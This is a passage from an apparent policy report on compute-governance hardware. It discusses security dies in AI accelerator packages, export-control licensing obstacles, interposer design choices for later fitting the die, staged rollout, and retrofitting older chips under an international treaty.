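The best compromise is probably a shared design for the keys, clock, licence checks and reports, with a different link circuit for each manufacturer. The states could review the shared part once and reuse its layout on every die made with the same process, but they would still have to image samples of each die.

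Export controls make it harder to share a supply of security dies. SemiAnalysis reports that GlobalFoundries received a light penalty for selling more than $17 million of chips without a licence to SJSemi, which packages Huawei's HBM and is on a US restricted list. GlobalFoundries also holds the US trusted foundry contract, so a security die it made could need an export licence to go into a Huawei accelerator, even if the die used a very old process.

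The treaty should settle licensing of the security die before production begins, either by permanently exempting the die or by letting a factory in each bloc make it from the published design. With an ordinary, revocable licence, one government could stop the other side's accelerator production.

Controls could also slow the replacement of old accelerators. Epoch's figures for frontier chips come mostly from developers that could buy new generations freely. A country with restricted access to new chips may keep its older ones in service longer, so the two sides of a treaty could reach the same coverage years apart.

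### Reserving a place for the die

Manufacturers could reserve a footprint for the security die before it is ready by leaving space on the interposer and providing the pads, power supply, test contacts and wires it will need. Until the die is available, the assembler could fill the space with a blank piece of silicon.

Packages sold with a blank in place of the security die would never receive one. Using blanks would still let the manufacturer start adding the die partway through a product generation, instead of waiting 12 to 18 months for the next compute die. The change would be fairly simple for a die that controls only reset.

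An interlock is harder to prepare for, since all the external traffic will eventually pass through it. The manufacturer could design two interposers for the same compute die, one that carries the links straight out of the package and one that sends them through the security die. Both versions would need testing, because the extra die changes the electrical path.

The first interposer would also give the host a way to build accelerators without supervision. At the switch, inspectors would have to count the remaining interposers of that type and watch the manufacturer destroy them and their masks. It would be safer to use the second interposer from the beginning and fit a temporary die that only passes data through. This die would have to be as fast as the final one but would need no keys or treaty rules.

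The states could also introduce the security functions in stages. The first die might only identify the package, keep time and check licences, and a later one with the same pads could monitor the external links. Producing the simpler die first could reveal manufacturing problems before the states relied on such dies for stronger claims.

Older accelerators also need work during this period. Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips and the chip supply chain among the measures that need work well in advance. They estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take 1 to 3 years. If that work also began in January 2027, it would finish between January 2028 and January 2030, before the first security dies entered volume production.
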